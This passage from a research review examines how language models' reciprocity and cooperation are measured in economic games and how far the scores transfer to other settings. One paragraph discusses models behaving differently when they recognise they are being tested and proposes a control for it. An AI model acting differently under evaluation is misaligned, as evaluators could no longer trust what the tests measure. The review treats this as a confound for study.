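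Other results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes current models less cooperative. Leng and Yuan found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 and Mixtral more prosocial and LLaMA 3 70B more self-interested. Among later models, turning reasoning on barely changed how strongly Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to their partners in Affonso's games. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round game, where the prompt told the model to maximise its points, Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected with or without reasoning.

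### Choosing whether to include reasoning

Researchers who want to predict how a model will behave in use should test it with the same reasoning setting it will have in use. Those who want to describe the model more generally should test it with and without reasoning, using the same payoffs and histories, and calculate a reciprocity score for each setting. Suppose reasoning lowers the rate of prosocial choices from 80 to 50 percent after a good history and from 55 to 25 percent after a bad one. The model has become much less generous, but its reciprocity score, the difference between its rates after good and bad histories, is still 25 points.

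If researchers run the games without reasoning and the answer is a single token, they can often read its probability directly instead of estimating it from many runs. But the model may not have worked out what the history means, as the results Tirapongprasert and colleagues obtained before any reasoning suggest. Researchers should therefore ask the comprehension questions both with and without reasoning, since a difference between the two versions' scores may reflect better understanding instead of different preferences.

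To analyse the reasoning, researchers need enough variation between runs of the same prompt, which usually requires a temperature above 0.2. They can then use the explanations to choose controls. For example, if a model often writes about equal totals, the most useful next test is one where the experimenter creates the same gap and Person A makes no choice.

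## What the scores say about a model's social dispositions

A model reciprocates in an experiment if it shares more after another player makes a generous choice than after a selfish one, and the difference remains when researchers control for unequal totals, future rewards and loaded words. Whether it would also reciprocate in another game, or when bargaining for a customer, depends on what caused the behaviour, which researchers disagree about.

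### Three readings

Leng and Yuan use "reciprocity" as a convenient label for statistical patterns that a model has learned from its training text and later tuning, without implying that the model has intentions or social awareness. People have written a great deal about returning favours and resenting insults, so a program trained to continue such text could make similar choices without caring about anyone. This interpretation requires the fewest assumptions, but it makes few predictions because a learned pattern can be narrow or broad. The most natural prediction is that models will reciprocate more reliably in situations that resemble the training text than in unfamiliar ones.

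Affonso goes further and describes "strategic personalities", dispositions that a model acquires from its developer's training and brings to its interactions. His best evidence is that all 25 models coordinated with partners 62 to 85 percent of the time, but some almost never cooperated and others usually did. He argues that the similar skill at coordinating comes from training text that the companies have in common, and the differences in cooperation from each company's own tuning. If he is right, a model that cooperates in one game should also trust and share in others, and models from the same company should resemble one another.

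Han and colleagues conclude that measures of cooperation "should not be treated as fixed model traits". Multiplying every payoff by the same constant leaves the incentives unchanged, yet it changed cooperation substantially, often raising it in some models and lowering it in others. On this reading, a score describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt and is little evidence of how it would behave under another.

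A model's cooperation can vary with context and still reflect a disposition, as long as the models that cooperate most in one setting also tend to cooperate most in others. People's cooperation also varies with the stakes, yet some people are more cooperative than others.

### From one game to another

A player with fixed preferences can still behave differently in two games, because the amount it must give up to help the other player by one point differs. Suppose a player puts a weight of 0.6 on its own payoff and 0.4 on the other player's. It keeps everything in a dictator game where each point given up adds one point to the other player. But it contributes in a public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the other player 0.8, because it loses only 0.4 tokens for the other player's gain of 0.8.

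Comparing models with people who faced the same prices removes this problem. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek gave more than people in both the dictator game and the public goods game. Qwen gave more than people in the dictator game but less in the public goods game. Prices can't explain Qwen's result, but its expectations about the other contributors might.

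Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, account for prices directly. They gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 500 scenarios in each of three games with a scripted partner. One was a public goods game. In another, both players could lose part of their tokens if they contributed too little between them, and in the third they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The players' choices also affected an environmental outcome. From these choices, the researchers estimated the weights in a single formula:

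utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff] − e × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

Here m, e and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the other player. A low contribution can come from selfishness or from poor planning, so Abels and colleagues also estimated how the model makes decisions. They allowed for a model that discounts later rounds, looks only one round ahead, follows its preferences loosely, repeats its last move or sometimes chooses at random.

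A formula fitted to one of the three games helped predict choices in the others. Weights estimated from a separate set of 15 preference tests, most of them established in behavioural economics, did not consistently do so. A dictator-style test may therefore not reliably predict how a model will act when several motives conflict.

Part of the transfer between games may come from models following instructions consistently, which makes it weaker evidence of a trained character. Abels and colleagues tested each model with 24 persona descriptions that told it what to value, plus one version without a persona. A model told to value only its own payoff in one game will probably follow the same instruction in another. The formula also has no term for how the partner has behaved, so it can show that distributional preferences carry over between games, but not that reciprocity does.

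The evidence on reciprocity is older and less encouraging. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) put ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in trust games and found that their reactions to the other player seemed random rather than stable. Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish had a larger effect than changing the model or the type of game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), by contrast, reports that each model family has a "fingerprint" that appears in both rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. But in rock-paper-scissors, a player can help the other only by losing and harm them only by winning, so a style common to both games is more likely to be a habit of play than a social preference.

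Affonso's trust scores broadly follow his cooperation rates, from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. He also had models play a Nash demand game, in which each player claims a share of a sum and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. Demands in games between models ranged from 32 to 51 percent, and Affonso says they were unrelated to cooperation rates, so a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time demands no less than others. However, the four Claude models that cooperated about 70 percent of the time played only scripts, not other models. He also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperative models may bargain more gently.

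### From one version to the next

The large shifts within OpenAI's and Google's model lines show that a trained character can disappear when a company changes its training, and Affonso calls these personalities unstable. He finds more continuity in how Anthropic's models write. He scored the wording of the models' reasoning from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a model's text is closer to that of its own company's models than to any other company's. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while the average for all companies was about zero.

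This similarity in writing is a poor guide to behaviour. The small and large Claude models wrote alike, but their cooperation rates differed by about 30 percentage points. The method uses word and phrase frequencies, so it may mainly detect a company's writing style.

### Familiar games and recognised tests

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so a model may repeat what textbooks say about it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can find an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing alone. It describes perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp fall on newly generated payoff tables. Because this is a test of calculation, it does not show that reciprocity would also fall on new payoff tables.

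*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than just recalling it. Its evidence is that the models played unfamiliar opponents, including other models and partly random scripts, that different models had different playing styles, and that their written explanations changed as they learned about an opponent. The unfamiliar opponents are the strongest evidence, because no text could list the right moves against them. But a model could still apply a general textbook rule, such as tit-for-tat, to any opponent. Different styles might only mean that the models learned different rules, and written explanations can leave out what drove a choice.

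Some prompts make the prisoner's dilemma very easy to recognise. Han and colleagues describe it as a criminal interrogation with penalties, the story that gave the game its name. A researcher could test for recognition by replacing the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 71, 47, 23 and 11. Each new payoff is 12 times the old one plus 11, so the incentives are the same but the numbers are unfamiliar. Since larger numbers alone can change cooperation, the researcher would also need a version with large but familiar-looking payoffs, such as 500, 300, 100 and 0.

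A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Leng and Yuan's reciprocity scores come from prompts that openly describe a laboratory experiment. Their practical cases don't, but those cases also change the stakes and the relationship between the parties. To isolate the effect of a test, a researcher could keep the payoffs and history fixed and present the choice as an experiment in half the runs and as routine office work in the other half. The researcher could then ask separate copies of the model whether each prompt looks like a test.

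### From games to realistic tasks

Putting the same payoffs into a different story is the smallest step towards a realistic task. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven decision problems. They used a model's choices in some descriptions to fit a regression that predicts choices from payoffs, then applied it to a new description. They compared its predictions with those of a regression fitted to the new description, using a distance that runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

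| Decision problem | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess, and small payoff tables | About 0.20 each |
| Public goods game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game and trust game | 0.53 each |

The games that researchers use to measure social preferences transferred worst. The distances overstate the problem, though, because they measure a worst case. If one regression always predicted an offer of 41 percent and the other always predicted 43 percent, the distance could be 1 even though the forecasts differ by only 2 percentage points. Dong and colleagues also found that knowing which description the model had read raised the share of variation in choices they could explain by about 8 percentage points without written reasoning and 3 points with it, averaged over the seven problems. The models in these averages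 were small or old, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) uses a setup further from the classic games, in which ten copies of a model work on tasks for 20 rounds and a copy loses nothing by helping another. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50 percent of the best possible result, but groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17 percent. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8, so this does not show that capability is irrelevant. A low result may also come from poor organisation rather than unwillingness to help.

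Four of those eight models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini) also played Affonso's games, but four are too few to tell whether game scores predict teamwork. Affonso notes that he has not tested negotiation in ordinary language. None of the studies discussed here compares a model's reciprocity in a game with its conduct in a realistic negotiation, so it is a guess that a model that reciprocates in games will also reciprocate in negotiations.

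On this evidence, Leng and Yuan's reading is the safest one for reciprocity. Affonso's reading has some support for distributional preferences, at least within one version of a model, but his word "personality" suggests more stability than he found. Han and colleagues are right to reject fixed traits, although their result does not rule out tendencies that hold on average across many prompts.

### How much reciprocity is desirable

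Neither a higher nor a lower reciprocity score is always better. An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does is easy to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models became more common. Without repeated play, reputation or another mechanism to support cooperation, the more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared, and payoffs fell across the population.

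Retaliating against every defection can lower both players' scores. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been earning 3 points each per round, and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the partner retaliates while the first player cooperates again. They then keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round. Two grim-trigger players would do worse, ending up with 1 point each per round for the rest of the game.

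A model can solve this by forgiving some defections. Suppose it always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. A partner who defects once and then cooperates can expect 5 + 3q points over those two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating in both, so the partner gains by defecting only if q is above one-third. The model can therefore forgive a third of defections without giving a patient partner a reason to defect. Two models that do this would recover from a mistake in three rounds on average, and each would have a reciprocity score of 67 instead of 100.

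Forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 percent keep the Claude models from getting stuck in mutual defection only in long games. At those rates, two copies that otherwise always returned cooperation would need 11 to 25 rounds on average to recover from one mistake. Affonso says the rates keep the models from getting stuck, but his prisoner's dilemma games lasted ten rounds.

These calculations assume that the model is protecting its own payoff. When it acts for someone else, other people's expectations matter too. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to imagine dividing £10 and rate how socially appropriate it is to give the other person each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half rated a person's decision, and half rated the decision of a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus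 for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others consider appropriate.

Both groups rated the equal split highest. But participants rated a model's decision as less appropriate than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7, by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was 0.20 even for an equal split. People seem to apply the same norm to models and humans but to be less comfortable with a model making the decision.

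In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated rejections of offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they did not rate a model's rejections significantly differently from a person's, and Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't oppose machines that enforce norms. The results are less clear for the lowest offers. Participants rated a model's rejection of an offer of 0, 1 or 2 out of 10 about 0.1 lower than a person's, but these differences were not significant after correcting for testing 11 offers. Since these low offers are the ones people normally punish, people may still object slightly to punishment by machines.

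Participants also thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from another person, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. This looks more like distrust of generous offers from models than anger at unfair ones. In both experiments, the players had no earlier history with each other, so the results don't show whether people want their own agent to return favours or punish bad treatment.

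### When reputation sustains cooperation

Indirect reciprocity can help a whole group, because it gives members a reason to treat people well even if they will never meet them again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two then switch roles and move on to partners they have not met before.

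Suppose donors help only those who have always helped. A player who helps then gives up c points now and receives b points in the next round. If the player values a point next round at a fraction γ of a point now, they do at least as well by helping when γ × b is at least c. If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 4, a player needs to value next round's points at least a quarter as much as current ones. The game must also have no known last round, because the last donor would gain nothing by helping, so the donor before them would have no reason to help either, and so on back to the first round. Donors also need to know how others have behaved.

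Zhu and colleagues supplied that knowledge through gossip. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told every agent to pursue its own long-term interest. The table shows how often agents helped in the game with no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
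| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. When the game had a known end, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) mostly did not help even with gossip, while some of the chat models still did. Cooperation generally rose when the prompt gave future points more weight. Helping, especially by the reasoning models, seems to be a way to build a reputation rather than a sign of a social preference.

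The agents gradually stopped helping a player who always defected. In another test, most models still earned more than two defectors who praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number was good. Each agent in the main experiment made only four decisions as a donor, so the scores do not show that cooperation would last.

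### What each design can support

A researcher can match the claim to the design as follows.

| Design | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One final choice after a randomly assigned good or bad history | The history changes this model's choices under this prompt | The model responds to A's intentions |
| The same choice, plus versions with no history and with a coin toss in place of A's decision | The model rewards or punishes deliberate conduct in this game | It will do so in other games or wordings |
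| Repeated games against fixed scripts | The model treats these opponents differently over many rounds | It has a social preference, since cooperation may pay |
| Groups with a reputation system | The system raises or lowers cooperation among these models | The models would cooperate without it |
| Several games and wordings with no persona | This version of the model has a general tendency | The next version will share it |
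| Game scores compared with the same models' conduct in real negotiations | The scores predict conduct in that kind of negotiation | The models have intentions or feelings |
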